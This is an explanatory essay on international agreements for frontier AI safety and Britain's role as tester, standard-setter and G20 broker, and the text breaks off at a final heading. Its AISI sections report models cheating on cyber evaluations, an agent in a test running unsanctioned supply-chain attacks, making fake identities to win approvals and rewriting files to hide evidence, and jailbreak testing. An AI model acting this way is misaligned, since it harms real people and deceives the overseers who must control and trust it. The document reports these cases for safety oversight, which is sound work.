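# International agreements on foundation models and the role the UK could play in them

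## Why foundation models raise questions that one country cannot settle

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that people can adapt to many tasks, from answering questions to writing software or designing molecules. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. EU law uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for much the same thing. A frontier model is a foundation model at or near the highest capability available at the time, so a model that counted as frontier in 2024 is unremarkable by the end of 2026. A few companies build frontier models, nearly all of them in the United States or China, and other countries are mostly users. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones.

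Britain has been unusually active in diplomacy on foundation models for a country that does not lead in building them. It hosted the first international summit on them in 2023 and set up the first government body to test them. In 2027 it will chair the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, where Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants leaders to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. How much these efforts can achieve depends on what governments can already do alone.

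### What a national rule can reach

Suppose a company in California trains a model and serves it to customers from data centres in Japan. Somebody in Britain uses it to find a weakness in a hospital's computer system and breaks in. British police can arrest the intruder if they can find them, but the company made the important decisions earlier, in California, when it chose how to test the model and which requests it should refuse. Japan could order the data centres to drop the model, but the company could rent machines somewhere else. Parliament could forbid the sale of untested models in Britain, which would have some effect on companies that want British customers. But that law would not stop an intruder in a fourth country from using a model that nobody had offered for sale in Britain.

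If the company had released an "open-weight" model, publishing its trained parameters so that anyone could download and run it, the hosting country could not have controlled access to it, and nobody could have recalled the copies. Only the government of the country where the model was trained would have had a clear chance to act before the release.

In November 2026 a cyberattack forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline, and Burnham told MPs that the attackers had used AI tools. AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reported that the authorities had not yet identified the attackers. Until they do, it is hard to say which country's police should investigate.

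*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), written by a group that included researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, argues that national regulation may fail to control the risks of AI even inside the country that passes it, because people can use AI products from other countries, and accidents and misuse also cross borders. The paper also cites estimates that the cost of the computation needed to train a model of fixed performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that took $100 million of computing to train in 2023 would take about $1 million in 2027, and developers in many more countries could afford to train it.

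Most frontier training happens in the United States, so it is fair to object that a strict American law would achieve much without a treaty, and may be all that is missing. Ho and colleagues reply that states expect a geopolitical gain from developing AI quickly, that opponents of regulation already argue from national competitiveness, and that such arguments may get stronger as the models improve. American legislators and Chinese officials each have a reason to hold back if they think the other country will not follow, and an agreement could weaken that reason on both sides. I think the objection is still right in one respect, because an agreement without the United States would leave out the country where a rule would work best.

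### Six jobs and five forms

International agreements can do several kinds of work. Ho and colleagues listed eight functions, split evenly between research and access to the technology, and making and enforcing rules. For the safety of frontier models, it is more useful to separate six jobs: agreeing the science, setting standards, testing models, sharing incident reports, verifying compliance and enforcing. Testing measures what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Verification uses evidence other than a party's own word to check that the party is doing what it agreed to do, which may involve examining data centres but no models.

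The forms of international agreement differ in what they commit the parties to. Governments endorse a declaration at a meeting but face no legal consequences if they ignore it. A memorandum of understanding is usually just as unenforceable but more specific, because it sets out who will send what to whom. A standard is a technical document on how to do something, and companies follow it by choice unless a law or contract requires them to. A treaty binds the states that ratify it. An agency is a permanent body with staff who can keep working after ministers' meetings end.

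| Job | What somebody has to do | Forms that suit it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agree the science | Get experts from rival countries to write down what they know about capabilities and risks | Declaration to commission the work, then a standing panel |
| Set standards | Specify tests and safeguards precisely enough that two laboratories apply them alike | Technical standard; treaty if states want to make it compulsory |
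| Test models | Obtain access to a model, preferably before release, and measure it | Memorandum between a developer and a government institute, or between institutes |
| Share incident reports | Tell other governments quickly what went wrong, including embarrassing things | Memorandum to begin with; treaty duty if parties hide incidents |
| Verify compliance | Inspect or measure without relying on the party's own account | Treaty that gives inspectors access, and an agency to employ them |
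| Enforce | Make a breach cost more than it gains | Treaty backed by national law, or by limits on trade |

The pattern in the table depends on whether the parties gain from cheating. Two institutes that agree on how to run a test gain little by secretly running it differently, so a memorandum is enough. But if two states agree to limit how large a model their companies may train, each gains by secretly exceeding the limit, and a declaration gives neither any assurance that the other is complying.

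Almost all international agreements on AI so far impose light obligations or none. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) surveys the main international instruments and finds only one treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. Britain, the United States and the EU have signed it, but it binds only those that ratify it and needs five ratifications to enter into force. It covers human rights and leaves each state to apply its principles domestically. The other instruments are non-binding "soft law": the OECD's AI principles (47 adherents), a scientific panel and a dialogue at the United Nations, regional guides, and the summit declarations.

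Whether an agreement is legally binding matters less than it may seem. Finke considers a treaty among the NATO states and China that caps the computing power a developer may use to train a model, and assumes that no signatory can switch off another's machines. The great powers would then comply mainly to protect their reputations, which is roughly why governments keep promises made in declarations too. A treaty can also give inspectors a right of entry. According to Finke, states granted that right over nuclear material because they already believed that nuclear war was an unacceptable danger. Without a comparable belief about AI, states probably won't admit inspectors, however well a treaty is drafted.

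Advocates of an agency therefore tend to propose creating it in stages. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), whose title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, proposes starting with evaluations of frontier models, moving to a network of government institutes, then using the AI summits to develop safeguards, and only then monitoring compliance.

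### The summits, from Bletchley to Geneva

Rishi Sunak's government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, endorsed its declaration along with the EU, and New Zealand joined a year later. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) describes the dangers of AI more frankly than any of its successors. The signatories saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" in the most capable models, named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns, and called many of the risks "inherently international in nature". They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of those risks and develop policies to address them, but accepted that national approaches might differ and set no deadline or minimum requirements.

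A smaller group met on the second day to discuss safety testing. The chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies, but not China. So from the beginning, China took part in agreeing the science but not in the practical work of examining models.

The more durable results of Bletchley were tasks that particular people then had to carry out. Ministers told the UK Parliament that Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of the field, would lead a report on the state of the science, and that Britain had launched an AI Safety Institute (AISI). According to Rachovitsa's *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, about 100 experts worked on the 2025 edition of the report with support from an advisory panel drawn from thirty countries, including China and the United States, and a British ministry ran the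 operation.

The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, added innovation and inclusion to the agenda. Its main result was a set of voluntary safety commitments from 16 AI companies. Later that year, several governments linked their AI safety institutes in an international network.

France and India co-chaired the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 and renamed the AI Action Summit. The emphasis had moved to putting AI to use and to its economic benefits. Business Standard (2025) counted 58 countries, the EU and the African Union as signatories of the statement on "Inclusive and Sustainable" AI. China and India signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. Fear of legal obligation can't explain the refusal, since the Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) shows that EU officials were processing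 the text as a non-binding instrument. The British government said the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and dealt too little with national security. Rachovitsa reads the refusal as Britain aligning itself with Washington's new priorities, and points to the renaming of AISI as the AI Security Institute the same month. The two explanations are compatible, and the government's objection had some merit, since Krishnamurthy (2025), in *AI Action Summit*, also reported that the summit had sidelined the discussion of risk. Rachovitsa also claims that AISI now works only on security, which looks too strong by late 2026, because Burnham has just cited the institute's view that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to control them, a safety concern of the kind raised at Bletchley.

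New Delhi hosted the fourth meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) counted 88 endorsers of the summit's declaration, including the United States, China, the EU and the UK, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives a later figure of 91 countries and international organisations. They agreed on voluntary principles under seven headings, such as wider access to AI resources, economic growth and trusted systems. According to the Hindustan Times' *India, UK bet on sovereignty to define the AI race*, companies also made commitments on data about how people use AI at work and on tests of how well models perform in different languages. These subjects are worthwhile but far removed from catastrophic misuse. The United States endorsed this text after rejecting the one in Paris, but that is little evidence of whether it would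 accept limits on its developers.

Geneva will host the next AI summit on 21 and 22 June 2027. Announcing it, the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, said the summit would concentrate on international law and commonly accepted rules, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. The official plan, in BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), puts less emphasis on rules. Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", with one priority for prosperity and one for safe and responsible use. The G20 leaders will meet in Manchester five months after the summit.

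The number of endorsers has roughly tripled in three years, but no summit has given anyone the power to inspect or penalise developers.

### Five positions and what divides them

The British government is seeking international agreement first and leaving dedicated AI legislation for later, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Some in Parliament want stronger domestic oversight sooner. There are five main positions in the wider debate.

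- Britain should be the tester and standard-setter, doing technical work that other governments can use, which is the thinking behind Burnham's offer of AISI's expertise to other countries in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.
- Britain should be a broker and use its G20 year to bring the large economies behind common safeguards, the course that Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, recommends.
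- Britain should lead a coalition of middle powers, meaning states with real diplomatic or technical weight that do not lead frontier development, and Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) makes a case for helping such cooperation along.
- Britain should press for a binding treaty and an international agency with inspectors, on the nuclear model.
- Britain should follow a larger jurisdiction or legislate at home first, a view that draws support from the writer Sebastian Mallaby, who argues in Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026) that Europe will have to follow the American lead.

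A government can hold more than one of these, and Burnham's clearly holds the first two. But they conflict with each other. A coalition that the US government sees as directed against it would make brokering harder, and a testing institute that relies on companies for access has to consider how they will react to a new law.

Much of the disagreement is about the UK's leverage. If American companies and the American government can ignore Britain without losing anything, then brokering is mostly ceremonial and following a larger jurisdiction is simply realistic. If they value access to British testers or customers, the first three positions all look better. People also disagree about the force of non-binding promises, which are most of what the summits have produced and probably the most that a G20 text can offer. Those who think such promises change what companies do will want the Manchester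 Compact even in a weak form, while those who don't will think the year would have been better spent on legislation or a treaty.

Verification matters most to supporters of a treaty, because a limit that nobody can check may disadvantage only the states that keep it. All sides also have to address whether the US and China will take part. Krasodomski thinks Britain needs both on board, whereas advocates of a middle-power agreement hope other countries can usefully start without them. On paper, China has been steadier than the US, and endorsed the declarations at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi. The US declined to sign the Paris statement, and in September 2026 President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

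## The case for the UK as tester and standard-setter

People who want Britain to act as the tester accept that it cannot order an American or Chinese developer to change a model or delay its release. But they argue that it can know more about those models than other governments do, and that a government that measures well will have more influence over the rules than the size of its market would give it. Any agreement on dangerous capabilities needs somebody to define them, design tests for them and judge how reliable the results are. Countries without their own testers will probably rely on the work of countries that have them.

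*Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, published by the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank, makes this case confidently. It argues that governments do not want to depend on developers' own claims or on classified American assessments, and concludes that London is for now the best place for an independent review when the next AI crisis comes. Its author is a Google public policy fellow, and Britain tests Google's models. In its first year, AISI gave another reason for states to do the testing: their national security expertise helps them judge which capabilities are dangerous.

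### How AISI tests a model

In November 2023, Sunak's government announced in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that it was putting the Frontier AI Taskforce on a permanent footing as AISI. The institute's stated mission is to give governments, in the plural, an empirical understanding of advanced AI. It is well funded for a body of its kind. AP reported in November 2026 that its American equivalent, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, which implies about $80 million for AISI.

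Much of AISI's work is on cyberattacks and chemical and biological misuse, but it also studies whether models would sabotage safety research or evade the people overseeing them. In February 2026 AISI announced grants from a £27 million fund it shares with partners. The grants support 60 projects on alignment, the problem of making models pursue the aims their developers intend.

Before AISI tests a closed model, it makes a voluntary agreement with the developer. According to CEPA, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft have all made one. Microsoft's agreement dates from May 2026 and covers tests of safeguards and high-risk capabilities. No British law requires a company to sign an agreement or prevents it from withdrawing.

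The developer then gives AISI access to a model before release. AISI focuses on models it expects to match or surpass the best available. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express (*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

AISI can test open-weight models without an agreement because it can download them like anyone else, though usually only after their release. In July 2026 AISI compared open and closed models on cyber tasks and found that recent open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A government could use this gap to estimate how long a closed model's safeguards will help before anyone can download a similar model without them.

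Once AISI has access to a model, it runs several kinds of test. Capability tests measure what the model can do, such as breaking into a simulated network, and testers often remove restrictions that the public version has. Safeguard tests measure how hard it is to find a "jailbreak", a trick that makes the model answer requests it should refuse. Other tests examine how the model behaves when nobody has asked it to misbehave.

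Test results depend heavily on how the test is run. AISI has found that letting a model use more computing power during a test changes its measured capability. It also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a model can score well without having the skill being tested. A score is therefore hard to interpret unless the testers also report how they obtained it.

AISI sends its findings to the developer, which can then strengthen its safeguards before the wider release. AISI publishes last, and only selectively. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* counted detailed public reports on only two models when AISI had tested 22, and AISI's summary of the results did not name the models. In 2026 AISI published findings on several named models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI has good reason to withhold some material, since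 a full account of a successful jailbreak would help people who want to use it.

AISI has been more open with its tools. It gives away Inspect, the software it uses to run tests, and in June 2026 it released an engineering playbook to help other organisations with what it calls "building their own AISI".

### A test of GPT-6 Astra

A result from September 2026 better illustrates what outsiders gain. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulations and found that it carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than previous OpenAI models did. In such an attack, the intruder tampers with software that the real targets will later install.

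A simulation cannot show how often Astra would do this for a customer, who will mostly give it other work. The comparison between models is more useful. The newer model went out of bounds more often than its predecessors, and AISI can run similar simulations on the next one. A buyer or a foreign government would find it hard to make that comparison without its own skilled testers.

AISI had encountered this behaviour itself earlier in 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out a series of actions by themselves) took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during what it called a routine cyber evaluation. AISI disclosed the incident and later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*, which appears to describe the same episode, reported that the model created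 fake identities to persuade people to approve its actions and rewrote files to hide the evidence, and that researchers stopped it after about an hour.

On 1 October AISI described changes to the security of its testing environment and admitted that work remained. The episode weakens its claim to be a reliable tester, although the disclosure sets an example of the incident reporting that governments want from companies.

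### The Network

British testing would have little influence abroad if every country tested differently. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments agreed to link their AI safety institutes. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) listed possible steps, including exchanging evaluations, creating them jointly and promoting international standards. Their network began work that November with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China has since set up an institute but is not a member.

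Members have tested models together. A July 2025 exercise examined AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats, mainly to improve the test methods. Britain and the United States have gone further, jointly testing Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release in late 2024 and assessing the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, in July 2026.

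The Network took its present name in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, and Britain became its coordinator. In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, DSIT, the British science ministry, attributed the change of name to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name drops the word "safety", which the United States had removed from its own institute's name that June, as Rachovitsa notes. The change probably made it easier for the United States to stay. As coordinator, Britain helps shape the Network's scientific work, but the announcement gave it no authority over the other members.

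The first guidance agreed by members of the Network (NAAIMES), *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), came out in July 2026. It is for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they did not build, and covers automated tests, in which software marks the answers. Under the guidance, an evaluator should first write down why it is testing and exactly what it wants to measure. It should then check that the benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, measures that and is not so easy that all the leading models score alike.

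The most specific advice concerns elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and settings until a model shows what it can do. An evaluator with 200 questions might experiment by hand with two to five, use 140 to 160 to compare prompts, and keep most of the rest hidden until the end. The proportions are a rule of thumb, but the reported score should come only from the hidden questions. Otherwise the evaluator may pick a prompt that happens to suit the questions it has already seen, and overestimate the model. Evaluators should also run each question several times, compare the automatic marking with human judgement, keep full logs, and read transcripts for signs that the model cheated or noticed it was being tested.

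The members' guidance does not cover how to build new tests, interpret results, or test safeguards, agents or a model's propensity to behave in a certain way. AISI's Astra test falls outside the guidance because it tested an agent and measured propensity. Even within the guidance's scope, the members could not settle whether cheaper tests that use less computing are good practice, or what an evaluator with little money should do first. No one yet knows how to measure a model's awareness of a test when the model gives no sign of it. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) promises further guidance, particularly on agents.

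The guidance also gives some idea of how much influence British testers have. It refers evaluators to AISI's protocol for the three-way split of questions, and it lists Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot as suitable software. But the members built most notably on a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, even though the American government spends far less on testing than the British government does.

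### Agreements with Australia, Canada and Norway

Alongside the Network, Britain has been signing agreements with individual countries. Three from 2026 differ in how firmly they commit the parties. In May, the UK government announced a memorandum with Australia in *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. A text that The St Kitts Nevis Observer published in October renews a 2024 partnership with Canada. Ministers signed the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* in Oslo on 12 November.

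| Partner | What the parties said they would do | What they left open or would explore | Legal position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Australia | Share information on frontier capabilities and research findings; develop best practice for testing | Staff exchanges | Memorandum of understanding; the announcement mentions no deadline or penalty |
| Canada | Work on interoperable security standards; share more information, using Five Eyes intelligence channels for sensitive reports; hold regular technical exchanges | Staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations | Renewed partnership; the announcement mentions no deadline or penalty |
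| Norway | Remain in regular contact | Sharing testing practice and knowledge of capabilities; cooperation on computing, defence and governance | Expressly creates no rights or obligations under international or domestic law |

The UK's agreement with Canada is the most useful for a standard-setter, because the two governments want standards that allow "recognition" of each other's security practices. If that worked, a developer who satisfied one country would not have to start again in the other. The agreement with Australia is narrower but assigns specific work to two named institutes. The statement with Norway covers the most subjects but commits the governments to the least.

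None of the three announcements commits either side to giving the other access to a model it is testing. Britain's 2024 agreement with the United States did provide for sharing access, but in September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them.

### The International AI Safety Report

Britain's partners in testing are mostly its allies, but the International AI Safety Report, the scientific review Bengio leads, also has China on its advisory panel. AISI coordinated the work and published an interim edition in May 2024 covering progress, risks and disagreements among experts.

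Coordinating a report of this kind involves recruiting contributors, managing drafts and handling governments' objections. Britain does not control the conclusions, and the report would lose its value if other countries thought that it did. Britain does gain a role in agreeing the common facts alongside China, which is not in the Network. The report cannot prescribe how laboratories run a test, however, so the method has to go into a standard.

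### How a test becomes a standard

According to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), standards in frontier safety can turn a regulation into working instructions, give companies clear guidelines and set a baseline that makes evaluations comparable. AISI can publish a method on its own website in a day, but many countries have to agree on a formal international standard.

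The main route for setting international AI standards is through the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which have a joint committee on AI. The UK's member is BSI, its national standards body. BSI or another national member proposes a standard, and work starts if enough members vote for it and offer experts. The experts draft a text, and members comment on it and then vote. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The process usually takes about three years.

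A European standard can carry more legal weight. The European Commission may ask the regional bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write a standard in support of an EU law. Once the Commission has accepted the standard and listed it in the EU's *Official Journal*, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. BSI still belongs to both bodies, so British experts can help write tests that have legal effect in the EU, even though Britain no longer votes on EU laws. The UK government also funds an AI Standards Hub, which techUK describes as bringing together BSI, the National Physical Laboratory and the Alan Turing Institute.

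Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported AISI's December 2025 estimate that the length of cyber tasks AI systems can complete unaided was doubling every eight months. At that rate, it would grow more than twentyfold in the three years a committee takes to finish a standard, and AISI has since found that the doubling has sped up. Formal standards therefore suit matters that change slowly, such as how to keep logs or report uncertainty. The tests probably belong in guidance that institutes can revise every few months.

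Burnham's government promised that AISI would publish proposed international technical standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* and Al Bayan's *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي*. As of 4 December, AISI had apparently not published them.

AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, is the best guide to what British standards will contain. It follows Burnham's commitment at the United Nations to work towards principles and standards for secure development and appropriate transparency. AISI argued that progress had outpaced several risk-management practices, and that dangers now appear earlier, while a company is still developing a model. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle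 frontier AI evaluation gaps*, likewise described the priorities as a response to gaps in training and evaluation. Standards based on these priorities would cover the developer's own operations as well as the finished model.

AISI said that it was not seeking to mandate requirements through this work and that best practice "could later inform formal technical standards". Seven weeks later, the government planned to propose international standards within days or weeks. ANI's *UK to Work With India on Developing International AI Safety Standards* reported Narayan as saying on 3 December that Britain would develop technical standards with India and other countries, which suggests that much of the drafting remained to be done. Whatever AISI brings to Miami will probably be closer to the Network's guidance than to an ISO standard.

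### Nobody has to act on the results

AISI can measure a model's dangers, but it cannot block a release or fine a developer. CEPA, though enthusiastic, accepts that the institute has no power to impose decisions on companies or governments. Critics can fairly say that Britain has built an excellent testing body without giving anyone a duty to act on its findings. Developers can also dispute those findings. According to Raconteur, OpenAI and Anthropic submitted models for testing but complained that the British and American institutes used different methods.

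Supporters reply that developers often act anyway. AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and CEPA reports that all of them were fixed before OpenAI released the model in 2025. Over successive generations of models, the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of forbidden request, also rose from minutes to several hours, although every system they tested still had some weakness.

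This is evidence of influence, but from easy cases. OpenAI had its own reasons to close a route to biological weapons, and it could make the repairs without giving up the product. A finding that called for a six-month delay would be a much harder test of a voluntary arrangement.

Governments act on measurements too. Burnham's warning to MPs relied on AISI's assessment, including its admission that it was "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress. The announcement of the Australian agreement cited AISI's research on cyber capabilities as a reason for urgency. In both cases the testers influenced what ministers worried about, but this is a weaker role than writing the rules.

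Once a test exists, others can attach obligations to it. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes an emerging division of labour in which standards bodies write technical requirements, national governments enforce obligations and independent evaluators check compliance. According to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, wants minimum standards for AI testing comparable to those in accounting, with certified auditors. Someone had to write the accounting rules that financial auditors rely on before courts could enforce them.

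The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, as the Network's guidance points out. British testers could supply companies that sign the code with methods that meet those conditions. But Britain has no comparable law, so any legal consequence of failing a British test would have to come from foreign legislation.

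## The case for brokering a G20 agreement

AISI can warn governments about a dangerous model, but they have not promised each other to act on its warnings. Burnham hopes to get such promises from the G20. At the United Nations on 22 September 2026, he presented Britain as an "honest broker" in a divided world and said it would begin with frontier AI, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports the offer. An honest broker is a go-between that rivals trust because it cares more about their reaching a deal than about who gains most from it.

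### Why Burnham chose the G20

Burnham told the UN that decisions about frontier AI were too important to leave to chance and that elected governments should make them. That argument is awkward to make to China, which has no competitive national elections and whose agreement he needs. He proposed following the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, in which he said small working groups agreed on principles for each country to implement itself. He wants similar global principles and standards for AI, to give governments the transparency and access they need to prepare for the risks.

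The method requires little of the US and China, since each would write its own rules and neither would hand authority to Britain or to a new body. The G20's membership is also about right. The Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* lists the members as 19 large economies, the European Union and the African Union, which together produce 85% of the world's GDP. Most of the countries that build frontier models or make the chips for them are members, and there are far fewer governments to satisfy than at the UN.

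The G20 also has a record of cooperation on AI, at least on paper. In September 2026, China and Russia both accepted principles on new technologies that the United States had proposed. Turobov (2025), at the University of Cambridge, analysed 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found that those dealing with the governance of AI never used the language of competition, race or rivalry. He concludes that the G20 built up cooperative governance while commentators were describing an arms race. The documents' language is weak evidence of cooperation, however, because any member can insist on removing a hostile phrase.

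Britain's neutrality is open to question. In the same UN speech, Burnham announced an AI alliance with the United States to protect critical infrastructure and praised AISI for working closely with the Americans. That may reassure Washington, but it gives Beijing less reason to see Britain as a neutral mediator. Burnham does not seem overconfident. When The Economist asked whether Britain could bring the two powers together on supervising AI, he said it "feels challenging", but that the risks would grow if governments did not try (Hornung, *Burnham: Putin not invited to next year's G20 in Manchester*).

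### The four guardrails

Burnham announced the Manchester Compact on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. 10 Downing Street published the Compact's central principle, that humans must always retain control over AI systems, and four one-line "guardrails" on which Burnham wants urgent international agreement. Few people know what form the Compact will take, according to a Politico report relayed by the Greek news site enikos.gr.

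**Human control.** Burnham says AI should do "what we want", and people should be able to "tell when it is going wrong and step in". Developers would have to test whether a model follows its instructions, watch for signs that it has stopped doing so, and keep a working way to shut it down. States would have to make developers do this, or at least check that they had. But Burnham has not said who "we" are, and a model that helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers is doing what its user wants. It is also unclear how anyone could step in once people have downloaded an open-weight model. Burnham mainly fears that AI will soon build its own successors with little or no human involvement, which would happen inside a company before any release. The guardrail could cover that stage, but he has not said what developers would then have to do or stop doing.

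Under the **openness** guardrail, governments and the public should hear about the risks, and developers should be "open about what they know and quick to report incidents". For a company, this would mean disclosing worrying test results as well as accidents. A government would need an office to receive the reports, rules to protect commercial and security secrets, and a policy on what to pass on to other countries. The guardrail doesn't define an incident, so an AI agent that leaves its test environment but does no damage might or might not count. The guardrail also has no deadline or penalty, unlike the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a domestic bill that Burnham promoted in the same announcement. That bill requires essential services such as health, energy and water to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and provides for fines.

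**Independent checks.** The third line is that "independent experts can check developers are managing those risks". This goes further than testing a finished model, because a checker would also need to see the developer's records and talk to its staff. A state would have to decide which experts qualify. The word "can" might mean that experts have a right of access, or only that they may check when a company agrees. In Britain, they currently have access only when a company agrees. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) warns that AISI's access to models before release has been under threat. Burnham has also not said whether a developer could pay its own checkers, or what would happen to a developer if it failed a check.

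**Public benefit.** The public should be confident that AI is "a force for good, not harm", and AI should be "built for science and medicine and kept out of the hands of bad actors". Building it for science and medicine is mainly a matter of public spending and needs little from developers. Keeping it from bad actors is much more demanding. Companies would have to vet customers and protect their models from theft, and governments would have to agree on who the bad actors are. The G20 includes Russia, which is under British sanctions, and China. Business Standard reported that a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster recently accused Washington of using safety limits to assert control over AI and criticised Anthropic for withholding its best models.

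None of the four guardrails deals directly with the pace of AI development, although pace is what alarms Burnham. He had just spoken to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whose November essay proposed risk assessments, audits and independent evaluators, much as the Compact does. According to IBTimes UK, Amodei also proposed measures to manage how fast frontier AI develops. Burnham may have left such measures out because they would be the hardest for the G20 to accept.

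### How a G20 presidency works

The G20 has no founding treaty and no permanent secretariat. Each year one member holds the presidency, chooses the priorities, chairs the meetings and writes most of the first drafts. Finance ministers and central bankers lead one track of the work. The leaders' personal negotiators, known as sherpas, lead the other, which covers subjects such as health, trade and digital technology. Ministers for those subjects hold their own meetings, and the sherpas gather the results into a declaration for the leaders.

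G20 members agree declarations by consensus, not by vote, so a government that dislikes a sentence can hold out until the others weaken or remove it. The chair has an advantage because everyone else has to argue from its draft. But the final declaration has no legal force, and the host's control of the agenda ends with its year as chair. After the financial crisis, the leaders compensated for this by setting up a separate body, the Financial Stability Board, to follow up their promises. Burnham has not proposed an equivalent for AI.

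Russia makes consensus harder to reach. Burnham has said that British sanctions would keep President Putin out of the country, but Russia will still be a member of the G20. At a G20 event in Atlanta in October 2026, European diplomats refused to appear in a group photograph with the Russian foreign minister. In September, ministers approved the American principles as the "Ministers of the G20 who assembled in Chapel Hill". Britain could use similar wording in Manchester if a member stayed away or refused to sign.

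### From Miami to Manchester

Burnham formally takes over the presidency from Donald Trump at the Miami summit in December 2026. British officials hope he can speak publicly about AI there, and plan to promote the four guardrails in private conversations. They do not expect a separate session on technology, according to the Politico report relayed by enikos.gr, and the war in Ukraine will probably dominate the summit. Jonathan Black, a former British sherpa, expects at most something "very high-level" on AI, such as a speech.

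Detailed talks will follow in 2027. Black said sherpas usually use their first meeting, in December or January, and another in March to work out what the leaders will try to agree. Britain therefore has about four months from the Liaison Committee hearing to turn four lines into something negotiators can work on. The Geneva AI summit in June will give it another chance to gather support outside the G20. The G20 leaders meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November.

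Burnham told MPs that November 2027 would be too late to agree safeguards. Reuters reported more mildly, in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, that he acknowledged the world could not wait for the summit to act. On either account, his timetable conflicts with his warning. Even if the length of cyber tasks that AI systems can complete unaided doubles only every eight months, as AISI's older estimate has it, that length would nearly triple between the hearing and the summit.

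Burnham could still be right to pursue the Compact if the work on it leads to earlier action. He has asked companies to be transparent now and has offered AISI's help in evaluating their models. Governments could also start using common tests before their leaders endorse them. At Manchester, the leaders would then give political backing to practices already in use. But companies and governments would be adopting these practices by choice, and the safeguards would be weakest in the year that worries him most.

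### Standards first, regulation later

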